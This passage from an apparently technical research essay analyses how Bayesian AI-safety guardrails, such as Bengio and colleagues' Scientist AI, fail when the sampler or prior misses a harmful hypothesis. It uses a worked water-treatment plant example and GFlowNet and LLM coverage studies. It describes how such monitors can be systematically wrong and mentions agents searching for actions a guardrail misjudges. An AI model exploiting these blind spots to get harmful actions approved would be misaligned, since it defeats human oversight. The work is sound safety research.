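At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by testing how well the posterior from the earlier data predicts each new observation. In one run with 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and recovered good predictions. In their experiments, SafeBayes did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right. Learning η by ordinary Bayesian methods did not correct the problem enough. They caution that it is not yet known whether the same failure occurs in real data.

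A lower learning rate would help the plant only a little. With η = 0.4, hypothesis A would need five years instead of two to reach the same odds over B. SafeBayes probably wouldn't select such a low value, because it selects a small η only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and here the posterior concentrates readily on A. No learning rate can restore a hypothesis whose prior is zero.

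### The case for assuming the truth is in the class

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues defend realizability. Their hypotheses are causal models written as programs. A model is *correct* if conditioning the prior on it gives the true probability distribution. They require the class to contain at least one correct model and give every model in it a prior probability above zero.

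They argue that this is plausible because the language includes natural language, mathematics and computer code of unrestricted length. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a computer program can carry out any step-by-step procedure, so they expect that the language can express every known scientific model. The prior's penalty on length keeps the total weight finite.

This is a good answer to the worry that the language is too poor, since an engineer could certainly express T4 in it. But the requirement is stricter, because a correct model has to reproduce the true distribution exactly, and known scientific models are approximations. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any family containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, because the physical world involves far more computation than the agent can perform.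 The world also contains the agent and other systems that may be more complex than the agent.

An unrestricted language can contain such a description, but a practical predictor could not run it. The defence thus tends to turn a hypothesis missing from the class into one that the sampler can't find or evaluate. This improves the posterior mathematically but may not improve the guardrail's output.

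A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* replies that it can be possible to learn which hypothesis is true without running it. For example, a hidden function might take a network of points and return either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked or the size of the largest group in which no pair is linked. Both are very hard to compute in general, but querying the function once with a fully linked network of n points reveals which it is, because the first answer would be n and the second would be one. According to a response in the same discussion, such cases are rare outside contrived examples. Knowing which hypothesis is true also doesn't help a guardrail unless it can calculate how much harm that hypothesis predicts from the proposed action.

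The prior causes trouble even with unlimited computing power. If the true hypothesis takes 60 more bits to describe than a simpler rival that leaves out the danger, the prior odds against it are 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, to one. At the rate of 0.037 a day from the earlier alarm example, data would take about three years to make the two equally probable. If their predictions differ only for an action that nobody has tried, the rate is zero and the odds never change.

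The worst-case guarantee is also useless in practice here, even though realizability holds throughout the example, because α has to be even smaller than the true hypothesis's tiny prior.

Bengio and colleagues also require the data to be informative, meaning that as the dataset grows, it must come to contain as much information about the causal model as all the observable variables together. But if nobody ever makes the configuration change, its outcome may never become observable. The data could then meet the requirement without containing any information about that outcome.

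They also expect the mechanisms that could sustain a difficult, coordinated harm to occupy a small part of the space of models, and they use this intuition to argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. If the intuition is right, it seems that a real hazard of that kind would also start with a low prior, and the guardrail would need strong evidence before giving it much weight.

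The paper's theorem measures harm with the posterior, not the unknown true distribution, and the paper leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. At the plant, if T4 is missing from the prior, the posterior probability of harm is 0.0018. A predictor that reports 0.0018 is then perfectly accurate by the theorem's standard, even if the true probability is 0.90. If T4 is in the prior but the sampler has missed it, the posterior probability is 0.0287, and the same report counts as an error. Better training can bring the predictor closer to the posterior, so it can in principle correct the error in the second case, but in the first it would only move the prediction closer to the wrong value.

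### Hypotheses about part of the world

One way to relax realizability is to allow hypotheses that don't describe everything. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists this as an open problem. A full explanation of the data will usually be too large to use in the calculations, so Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that need only partial explanations, similar to the cautious stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong. Such bounds might also remove the need for a positive prior on a single, fully correct model.

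In the alarm example, hypothesis B was right about the pumps but lost its weight because of its alarm rate. A partial hypothesis could avoid this by stating only that the change is dangerous and leaving out the alarms.

The difficulty is how to weigh such a hypothesis against the data. If S is the statement about the pumps, its likelihood is an average over all the complete hypotheses T that agree with it:

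P(D | S) = sum over T of P(T | S) × P(D | T)

To calculate this, the guardrail has to fill in an alarm rate after all. If every available completion has a poor alarm rate, S loses weight just as B did. Bengio and colleagues have not yet derived a bound that avoids this. Even with such a bound, the guardrail would still need a language that can express S and a search that can find it.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's AI alignment theory research, instead lets a hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified. Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from the premise that an agent cannot learn a complete description of a world more complex than itself, but may be able to learn some of its properties. Their example is a sequence in which every other bit is 0. The hypothesis for this property alone is the set of all probability distributions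 that satisfy it, with the remaining bits left free. The agent then evaluates each policy by its worst expected result across the set.

Researchers call such a set a *credal set* if it is closed and convex. It is easy to confuse with the credible set of the worst-case rule, but a credal set is a single hypothesis that allows a range of probabilities, while the credible set contains hypotheses that each give one probability of harm.

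*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the benefit with a betting game that has two questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Omega, who is good at predicting both the answers and the players' bets, chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes he'll be right half the time, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can choose one he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid's hypothesis leaves Omega's method of choosing unspecified, so she considers the worst case and refuses to bet. An agent that searches for actions its guardrail misjudges is much like Omega.

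A guardrail could adapt the idea by using the highest harm probability that each credal set allows. Suppose one hypothesis limits the probability of harm from the configuration change to at most 0.001, and a second sets no limit, so its worst-case harm probability is one. Infra-Bayesian agents can still put ordinary prior weights on different credal sets, so the guardrail could take a weighted average of the two worst cases. With C = 0.01, it would approve the change only if the second hypothesis had less than about 0.9% of the weight. The guardrail would therefore block an action by default when it had too little information about the harm, and the builder would have to supply hypotheses that limit the harm probability before the agent could do anything new.

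Those limits have to be true. Appel and Kosoy still assume that the real environment is consistent with at least one model in the class, meaning that after every possible history its probabilities lie within the sets that the model allows. This is much weaker than requiring an exact description. In one of their examples, a household robot's models could give definite probabilities for how objects move but only a range for what people do. A model that allows anything is always consistent with the truth, but it guarantees nothing useful. If the hypothesis that caps the harm at 0.001 is false and takes nearly all the weight, the guardrail will approve the dangerous change as readily as an ordinary Bayesian guardrail would.

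The existing results also do not address how to prevent a first disaster. Appel and Kosoy bound *regret*, which here is the gap between the total reward an agent could have secured in the worst case and the total it gets. For learning over repeated episodes with a limited number of states, their bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes. A hundred times as many episodes would cut the bound on regret per episode by a factor of ten, compared with about 4.6 for the best earlier bound. But an agent can meet such a bound and still make serious mistakes while it learns. Each episode starts afresh, so a disaster counts as at most one very bad episode, even though it could be irreversible at a real plant.

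Computation is another obstacle. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient, and *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which replaces a bandit's fixed reward distributions with credal sets, leaves open when its method can run efficiently. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in a test where some of the uncertainty had no meaningful probabilities, and it reduced to ordinary Bayesian updating when every hypothesis was a single distribution. However, it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It represents each belief by a finite list of extreme cases, and nobody has shown how to do the same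 for hypotheses written in natural language or code.

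## Why a dropped hypothesis leaves no trace in the sampler's output

Suppose the guardrail at the water-treatment plant can express T4, the hypothesis that the dosing pumps use the setting, and that T4's true posterior is 3%. The amortized sampler never produces T4. It draws the other three hypotheses in the right proportions, so their weights rise from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.12 to about 0.619, 0.258 and 0.124. The *missing mass*, which is the total posterior weight of the hypotheses that the sampler fails to produce, is 0.03. Every rejection rule now approves the configuration change:

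| Rule | Value with T4 | Value without T4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.0287 | 0.00175 | 0.01 |
| Maximiser | 0.90 | 0.001 or 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Worst case, α = 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Log-odds excess over the default | 3.4 | 0.56 | 1 |

The last row assumes a margin m of 1 and a harm probability of 0.001 if the plant does not change the configuration. Without T4, the maximiser rule has two possible values because T1 and T3 tie for the largest product.

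The sampler has lost only 3% of the posterior, but the average harm probability has fallen by a factor of 16. The error equals the missing mass times the gap between the missing hypothesis's harm probability and the average of the rest, which is 0.03 × (0.90 − 0.00175). If the missing hypotheses predicted harm with certainty, a missing mass of just over 0.8% would bring the average below C, so a sampler that covers 99% of the posterior can still be unfit for this decision.

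### A perfect training score

Write P for the true posterior and q for the distribution of the sampler's draws. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them depends on which of the two supplies the average:

KL(q‖P) = sum over T of q(T) × ln(q(T) / P(T)) = −ln 0.97 ≈ 0.03

KL(P‖q) = sum over T of P(T) × ln(P(T) / q(T)) = ∞

KL(q‖P) averages over the hypotheses that the sampler produces. The sampler gives each of these 1/0.97 times its true posterior probability, and T4 doesn't enter the sum. KL(P‖q) averages over the true posterior, which includes T4, and T4's term is infinite because q(T4) is zero. An engineer can draw from q but not from P, so estimates from the sampler's draws tend to resemble KL(q‖P), which penalizes a dropped hypothesis only slightly. Even if the sampler dropped half of the posterior mass, KL(q‖P) would be only 0.69.

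Generative flow networks have the same problem when they train on their own draws. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, analyse the standard losses, which measure how far a network is from balancing its flows. If there is only one way to build each hypothesis, one of these losses, called trajectory balance, simplifies to:

loss(T) = ½ × [ln(Ẑ × q(T) / R(T))]²

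R(T) is prior times likelihood, and Ẑ is the network's estimate of the normalising constant Z, the sum of R over all hypotheses. For T1, T2 and T3, q(T) is too high by a factor of 1/0.97. If Ẑ is 3% too low, the two errors cancel and the loss is exactly zero for all three. The engineer would notice the low Ẑ only if she knew Z.

Hu and colleagues assume that every flow is positive, so a network of the kind they study would give T4 a tiny probability instead of zero. If that probability is one in a million, the loss at T4 is about 53, but the average loss over the sampler's own draws is only about 0.00005. A batch of 10,000 draws has a 99% chance of leaving T4 out, in which case the measured loss would be practically zero.

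They prove a bound that shows what is missing. The sum of the two divergences is at most

c × √(2 × coverage factor × average loss)

where c measures the total disagreement between the network's forward and backward flows and is at most 2 for this loss. The coverage factor is large if the disagreement lies where training seldom looks. At the plant, half of the disagreement is at T4, which training visits once in a million draws, so the factor is about 500,000. The bound comes to 0.44, and the true sum is 0.31. But an engineer who didn't know about T4 might suppose that training covered everything well and set the factor to 1, its lowest possible value. She would then calculate a bound of 0.02 at most. If training never visited T4, the factor would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

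The loss works well once somebody supplies the right hypothesis. Flow networks can train on examples from any source, and a single evaluation of T4 would produce an error large enough to notice. But nothing in the existing draws indicates that T4 is the example to try.

### Bad luck or a missed mode

A correct sampler can also fail to produce T4 because it draws a limited number of hypotheses. A hypothesis with probability p is absent from N independent draws with probability (1 − p)^N (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *HypoSpace*). For T4 and 100 draws, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05. If the guardrail took 100 fresh draws for each decision, it would overlook T4 about once in 21 decisions. In the other 20 it would usually block the change, since even one draw of T4 raises the average to about 0.011.

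If q(T4) is 3%, a batch can miss T4 by chance, but more draws soon make that unlikely. Ninety-nine draws include T4 with 95% probability, and with 300 the chance of missing it is about one in 9,000. If q(T4) is one in a million, reaching 95% takes about three million draws. If q(T4) is zero, no number of draws will help. A batch of 100 without T4 looks the same in all three cases, and larger batches distinguish them only for someone who already expects T4 to appear.

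Parts of this argument have been published. Bengio names missing modes as the main danger in his essay on cautious Scientist AI, Hu and colleagues prove that a small loss is informative only with good coverage, and Chen and colleagues show that a generator can produce only valid hypotheses and still leave many out. None of them calculates what happens to a guardrail's decision. The plant figures and the diagnostic results for the plant below follow from the definitions and are not experimental results.

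### What the usual checks can detect

An obvious check is whether the draws agree, but they agree more closely when T4 is missing. With T4 present, the standard deviation of the harm probability across draws is about 0.153, because a few draws give 0.90 and the rest are near zero. Without T4 it is about 0.0013. For 1,000 draws, the usual 95% interval for the average would run from about 0.019 to 0.038 with T4 and from about 0.0017 to 0.0018 without it. Dropping T4 therefore makes the estimate look more than a hundred times more precise. A builder who treats close agreement as a reason for confidence will trust the guardrail more when it is missing the only hypothesis that gives a high probability of harm.

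The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses repetition to judge how much a sample has missed. It divides the number of hypotheses that have appeared exactly once by the number of draws. If 100 draws contain T1 62 times, T2 26 times and T3 12 times, nothing has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. This is correct for a sampler that has dropped T4, because the method estimates the chance that the next draw *from this sampler* will be new, not whether the sampler lacks a hypothesis. A high estimate is still useful because it means that the batch is too small. A low one is only weak evidence that no hypothesis was missed by chance, since a correct sampler that happened to miss T4 in 100 draws would also give an estimate of zero.

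It is more promising to train a second sampler separately and compare the results. If only one of them misses T4, the other will produce it in about 3% of its draws. The engineer can then calculate T4's weight and see that the first sampler should have found it. Suppose each sampler has a 20% chance of missing T4. If the failures are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time, but if they have a common cause, both may miss it up to 20% of the time.

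Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. Suppose that out of 100 plausible hypotheses, the same 50 are unreachable for both samplers. Each sampler finds 40 of the other 50, and by chance they have 32 in common. The standard estimate of the total is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, so it misses all the hypotheses that neither sampler can reach. Two samplers could easily miss the same hypotheses if they build them in the same steps, train on the same examples or start from the same language model. Changing only the random seed removes none of these causes.

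*Simulation-based calibration* has a real chance of finding T4. The tester draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates plant logs from it and runs the sampler on those logs. She ranks the harm probability under this true hypothesis against those of, say, 99 draws from the sampler, breaking ties at random. If the sampler is correct, each of the 100 possible ranks is equally likely. If the four priors match the weights at the plant and the simulated logs never separate the hypotheses, T4 will be the true hypothesis in 3% of the runs. In those runs, its harm probability of 0.90 will rank above every draw. Over 1,000 runs, the top rank will come up about 40 times instead of the expected 10, too large a difference to be chance. Nobody needs to have thought of T4 beforehand, because the test takes its hypotheses from the prior, not the sampler.

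The test is much weaker outside a toy example. T4 could have a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and still reach a posterior of 3% if the real data strongly favoured it over simpler hypotheses. Simulations from the prior would then almost never include T4. If a language model supplies the "prior" draws, they may miss the same hypotheses as the sampler. The tester also has to rank a quantity related to harm, because a ranking of alarm rates would look almost normal when T1 and T4 predict the same alarms. A sampler that ignored the data and always returned the prior would also pass the test.

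A learned estimate of the sampler's error has a similar problem. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating the predictor's error explicitly, so that the guardrail could be more cautious when the error is likely to be large. They also list efficient approximation of the posterior with calibrated uncertainty as an open problem. Such an estimator could help a lot with hypotheses near those in its training data, but it has no obvious way to learn about a separate mode if that data comes from the same sampler. Comparing the represented hypotheses with the plant's logs wouldn't reveal the gap either, because T1 fits the logs as well as T4 does.

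### Language models that repeat themselves

The short-term guardrail would be a fine-tuned language model, so it matters how well such models cover the alternative hypotheses. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on problems for which a computer could list every hypothesis that fits the observations. In one task, the model received the effects of disturbing one variable at a time and had to propose causal graphs that would produce them. The researchers requested as many proposals as there were correct answers, then measured the share of proposals that fit the data (validity) and the share of the full list that the model found (recovery).

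GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 all recovered more than 99% of the list on graphs with six variables. When the experimenters gave them problems with 160 admissible graphs, every proposal was still valid, but recovery fell to 71.2% for GPT-5, 72.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57.7% for Grok-4. An engineer who checked only validity would not have noticed the missing graphs.

Those percentages could reflect a limited budget as well as missed modes. Even a sampler that drew uniformly from 160 graphs would find only about 63% of them in 160 independent draws, because many draws would be repeats. GPT-5 and Gemini found more than that, but they should have, because the task also gave them a record of earlier proposals to avoid.

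A test with a larger budget better shows whether the models missed hypotheses through bad luck or for another reason. In a harder task, the models proposed logical formulas linking the traits of two parents to a trait of their offspring. Chen and colleagues raised the number of proposals to three times the number of admissible formulas. For an even sampler with independent draws, expected recovery would rise from about 63% to 95%. Actual recovery fell by 1.4 percentage points for GPT-4o, rose by 1.8 for Claude Opus 4 and fell by 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the randomness settings made no consistent difference either. Extra draws would have recovered most formulas missed through bad luck, so most of this loss must have another cause. Duplicate proposals caused some of it, but the stronger models also proposed formulas that broke the rules or did not fit the data.

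The same task provides the clearest example of a shared blind spot. None of the seven models found any admissible formula with more than three operators, although GPT-5 found 61.2% of the simpler ones. Comparing the models' results would therefore have given no hint that the more complex formulas existed.

The experimenters next specified how complex each proposal should be. Grok-4 then found 17.2% of the complex formulas, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and LLaMA 3.3 found 3.4% each, while the other three models still found none. GPT-5's overall recovery dropped by 7.7 points because it made fewer attempts at simple formulas. The experimenters divided the attempts among complexity levels according to the true number of formulas at each level, which the builder of a real guardrail would not know.

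Some of this bias is expected, because the benchmark counts every admissible hypothesis equally, while a correct sampler with a simplicity prior would produce complex ones less often. It should still produce them sometimes, and the dangerous hypothesis at the plant is only about four bits longer than the safest one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well cover more hypotheses. On a real problem about yeast genes, two of the tested models, GPT-5 and Grok-4, already recovered every hypothesis consistent with the experiments.

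Scientific questions outside a benchmark have no complete list of answers, but researchers can compare different models' ideas with people's. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, started from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted each paper's puzzle and background, removed hints of the authors' own hypotheses, and asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses. They sent each paper's authors five of the proposals to rate, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

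The 19 models without built-in reasoning produced very similar ideas for the same paper. The five reasoning models ranged more widely and differed more from one another, so a builder who wants several hypothesis generators should probably include some of them. Bao and colleagues measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the texts rather than by using the scientists' ratings, and ideas with similar wording can propose different mechanisms. Their result is evidence of narrow coverage, but it can't be used to calculate the missing mass because nobody knows the true posterior for these questions.

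Their finding about null hypotheses bears more directly on overlap checks. A null hypothesis claims that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. People rarely proposed such hypotheses, and every model proposed them even less often, including two research systems that could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that published science contains too few negative results for the models to learn from. A guardrail may need a null hypothesis such as "The safety interlock has no effect on the dosing pumps", which predicts harm from a change that everybody expects the interlock to make safe. Running several models would offer limited protection if all of them rarely proposed null hypotheses.

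Expert review also has weaknesses as a check on coverage. The scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as more probable, and were more willing to adopt them. More basically, the scientists rated only hypotheses on the list, so even 25,139 sets of ratings contain no direct information about hypotheses that no model proposed.

### Samplers compared with an exact posterior

Flow networks trained on causal graphs have done better, at least on small problems. Five variables allow only 29,281 graphs, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) uses simulated data on this scale to test how closely a sampler approximates it. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* reports such a comparison for 20 randomly generated networks. The sampler's probabilities for features of the graph, such as whether one variable directly influences another,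 correlated strongly with the exact ones.

This is good evidence that lost modes are not inevitable, but it doesn't rule out a loss as small as T4. Removing 3% of the posterior and rescaling the rest can change the probability of any feature by at most three percentage points, which could easily go unnoticed in a strong correlation. A better test for a guardrail would be to list the exact posterior's most harmful graphs and check how often the sampler produces each one.

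The training method also matters. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) compared samplers trained by several methods with exact posteriors on graphs of up to five variables. All the methods were accurate with three variables. As the graphs grew, methods that could train on examples from outside the sampler's current distribution stayed more accurate than those restricted to its own draws. We would expect this from the loss calculation at the plant, where training the sampler on its own draws would barely change it.

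In larger spaces, the sampler must generalise because training cannot visit every hypothesis. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) found that networks could keep producing too many low-reward objects even after extensive training. This error reduces the weight on plausible hypotheses but does not necessarily remove any. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) explains why a learned sampler might still find modes that it did not encounter in training. If three known modes lie at three corners of a grid, the network may generalise to a fourth mode at the remaining corner. This could work for a hazard that resembles known ones, but it seems less likely to work for T4 if the control network and the dosing pumps are separate in every training example.

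Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) also uses causal graphs generated from known networks as a test. But a sampler can be compared with an exact posterior only on small networks, because exact algorithms are feasible only for about twenty variables or fewer, according to *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025). A guardrail whose hypotheses are written in natural language and code would be far beyond that limit, so its builder could not measure the missing mass with such a comparison.

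## Whether one missing hypothesis causes the same error in many decisions

A guardrail that has lost T4, the hypothesis that the dosing pumps use the setting, will underestimate the danger of every configuration change that affects those pumps. This is a problem for the main safety result in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues. The paper argues that serious harm would take many errors in the same direction, and that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that makes them.

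### Why coordinated errors should be rare

The argument covers harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than A_safe, their limit for a whole deployment. They measure the increase with the exact posterior.

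Training minimises a loss that grows as the predictor departs from the posterior and equals zero only when the two match. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible losses into narrow bands, so the predictors within a band are about equally inaccurate overall. They then define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network is still random.
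- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

Their theorem multiplies the two:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of those fractions, so it can't exceed that limit either. If one untrained predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise the fraction a hundredfold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten million. The limit holds at every step of training, so it also covers a predictor deployed before training finishes.

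The theorem is useful only if the product is small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice. They expect R_shell to be small because a predictor can be wrong in an enormous number of ways, very few of which would keep a harmful plan going. Bengio similarly argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

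They expect a modest C_bad because of *consequence-invariance*, which means that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who has to predict the result of a World Cup match he is playing in. He can make sure he is right by predicting that his team will lose and then throwing the game. The Scientist AI design avoids this incentive by training only on a fixed dataset, collected before the predictor gives any answers. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared a feature that training does reward, such as a good fit to the data.

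### Ten thousand errors or one

Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how rare dangerous predictors are. The harm they consider is severe damage to the mental health of many initially healthy users. For this to happen, the guardrail would probably have to accept a long series of harmful responses. They suppose that each of 100 users has 100 safety-critical turns, and that 1% of the predictors in a loss band would make any particular error. If the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

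They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of dangerous predictors, however strongly their errors are correlated. This makes the theorem more general, but it also means the theorem does not support a number like 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Suppose that constant reassurance gradually makes users dependent on the chatbot, and that a predictor lacks this hypothesis. It will judge each reassuring reply to be harmless, for every user. If 1% of the predictors in a band have this gap, then 1% of them make all the errors:

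| Cause of the errors | Fraction making all 100 errors for one user | Fraction making all 10,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, 0.01 each | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| One shared miss, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One shared miss, 0.000001, plus independent misses | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Even a one-in-a-million chance of a shared miss makes the independent misses irrelevant. The errors also go in the same direction without any hidden goal. Leaving out a hypothesis that predicts more harm than the others always lowers the average predicted harm, so every affected estimate is too low.

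Most missing hypotheses are probably much less serious than this. Many have nothing to do with harm, and sometimes another hypothesis predicts the same danger for a different reason. The fraction of predictors with a disastrous gap could therefore be well below 1%, but finding out would take evidence other than a count of the errors.

A harm that requires many failures can still be fairly probable if the failures have a common cause. Suppose the agent at the water-treatment plant proposes 100 changes to the dosing pumps, and the guardrail approves them all. Each change has the harm probabilities from the original example, and a disaster requires at least 50 changes to go wrong. The average harm probability is 0.0287 per change, so if the outcomes were independent, the probability of a disaster would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹. But under T4, which has a posterior of 3%, about 90 of the changes would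 go wrong, so the true posterior probability of a disaster is about 0.03.

Experience would not necessarily correct the guardrail either. Suppose the first change causes harm and the engineers update the weights immediately. If T4 is among the hypotheses, its posterior rises to 94% and the estimated probability of harm from the next change rises to about 0.85. Without T4, the accident can only be explained as bad luck, so the estimate rises from 0.0018 to just 0.0027, and a second accident would raise it to 0.0038. It can never exceed 0.005, the highest estimate under any remaining hypothesis, so a guardrail with C = 0.01 would keep approving the changes.

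The Scientist AI design would probably respond even more slowly, because its dataset is fixed and the consequences of deployment can enter only the dataset for a later training run. The software around the predictor may include the deployment history in its questions, but a builder should also have a separate rule that stops the agent after an accident.

An untrained network can also approve all 10,000 chatbot turns, because it puts the probability of harm near one half with or without each response. The guardrail proposed by Bengio and colleagues compares the log-odds of harm in those two cases, so the added risk is close to zero and the guardrail accepts everything. The researchers point out that starting near one half keeps the network away from very low harm estimates, but this does not prevent the approvals. If the chatbot is harmful, nearly all such networks could count as dangerous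 guardrails, and R_shell could be close to one because it uses the worst band. A sharper version of the bound, in the paper's appendix, treats each band separately, so these high-loss networks would not weaken the bound for a well-trained one.

### The Explainer as a common source of gaps

The 2026 predictor can answer a question directly or average over statements proposed by the Explainer, a trained network. To average, it estimates how probable the statements are and how probable harm would be if each were true or false.

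The Explainer doesn't have to mention T4 for the answer to be right. Suppose it proposes only "T1 is true". This has a probability of 0.60, and the harm probability is 0.001 if it is true. If T1 is false, T4 accounts for 7.5% of the remaining weight, and the correct harm probability is about 0.0703:

0.60 × 0.001 + 0.40 × 0.0703 ≈ 0.0287

The predictor therefore needs a good estimate for the case where every proposed statement is false. If it has never learned about T4, its estimate for that case will be around 0.003, and the average will drop to about 0.0018.

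The Explainer also affects what the predictor learns. During training, it proposes unobserved statements that might explain the data, and the predictor learns by assigning probabilities to them. An Explainer that never proposes T4 could keep the predictor from learning about it, then omit it again when the guardrail has to make a decision. Every decision about the dosing pumps would have the same gap, whether the predictor answered directly or used the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation and not as an independent source of truth, but it saves computation by leaving some hypotheses out.

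Drawing fresh samples for each decision doesn't help if the Explainer has lost T4 completely, because the guardrail will still miss it every time. If T4 instead made up 3% of the draws, a guardrail that took 100 draws per decision would have about a 10⁻¹³² chance of missing it in 100 decisions in a row.

When a question involves somebody's claim, the design requires the Explainer to include the truth of that claim among its statements. If a maintenance manual includes the claim that the dosing pumps use the setting, the guardrail must consider T4 in any question that involves the manual. This safeguard should help with hazards that somebody has written down, if the software finds the right document. It can't help if nobody has ever suggested that the pumps use the setting.

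Bengio and colleagues also argue that requiring explicit explanations makes deception harder. Each statement in an explanation has a probability, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so a chain of reasoning can't easily be plausible at every step and still reach a harmful conclusion. This is a reasonable defence against false statements, but a missing statement need not create an inconsistency. A predictor that has dropped T4 and is otherwise perfect gives the answers that an ideal Bayesian would give after learning that T4 is false. These answers are consistent with one another, so tests with paraphrases, implications and contradictions would reveal no error unless they included T4 itself.

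### How far the replies go

Bengio and colleagues explicitly include ordinary approximation error in their argument. They claim that sustained harm requires a structured pattern of errors, whatever the cause, and that such patterns are rare within a loss band. The theorem therefore covers a predictor that has lost T4, even if it has no goals.

The theorem doesn't show whether such predictors are rare after training. Suppose 1% of training runs lose a hypothesis whose absence makes the predictor dangerous. The theorem would still be true, but its bound, C_bad × R_shell, would have to be at least 0.01. If R_shell were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, C_bad would then have to be at least 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁸.

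Training could raise the dangerous fraction this much without any signal that rewards harm. A random network has no explanation of the plant, so its errors on different questions may have little in common. Training teaches it a small number of explanations that apply to many questions, which lets it generalise but also means that one gap in those explanations can affect its answers to all of them. Consequence-invariance is a good reason to think that training won't select for dangerous predictors, but a hypothesis can be missing because training didn't search thoroughly enough.

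The appendix supports the claim that dangerous predictors are rare with a geometric argument that depends on how many independent ways a predictor can be wrong. The simplest version treats a predictor's errors as an arrow pointing in a random direction in a space with very many dimensions. The predictor is dangerous if too much of the arrow's squared length lies along the directions relevant to the harm. If there are a million dimensions and 10,000 of them are relevant, the average share is 1%. If danger requires a share of 2%, the formula puts the dangerous fraction of predictors below about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. With 100 dimensions and one relevant direction, the average share and the danger level are the same, but the formula only puts the dangerous fraction below 0.82.

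A shared explanation can reduce the effective number of dimensions because it changes many answers together. Bengio and colleagues define the number of relevant directions as the effective number of *independent* errors, and one missing hypothesis may count as only one error. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors may be much more common if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, where the loss hardly changes. Dropping T4 could be such an error, because a loss computed from the sampler's own draws barely changes when a small mode disappears.

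To make such errors more visible, they require training to give a minimum weight to safety-relevant questions. This should help if the training target for those questions reflects T4. But nobody can calculate the exact posterior to supply that target, and an approximation built from the Explainer's proposals may also omit T4.

Another reply is that the paper's exclusion for honest mistakes covers only "uncoordinated" ones, so it doesn't apply to a predictor that lacks T4, whose honest mistakes are coordinated. LawZero's public explanation, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is less clear about such cases. It states that serious harm requires the system to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, but mistakes can be coordinated without dishonesty. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, compares the predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what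 the weather is. If such a model had no representation of hurricanes, it would underestimate the wind every time one approached.

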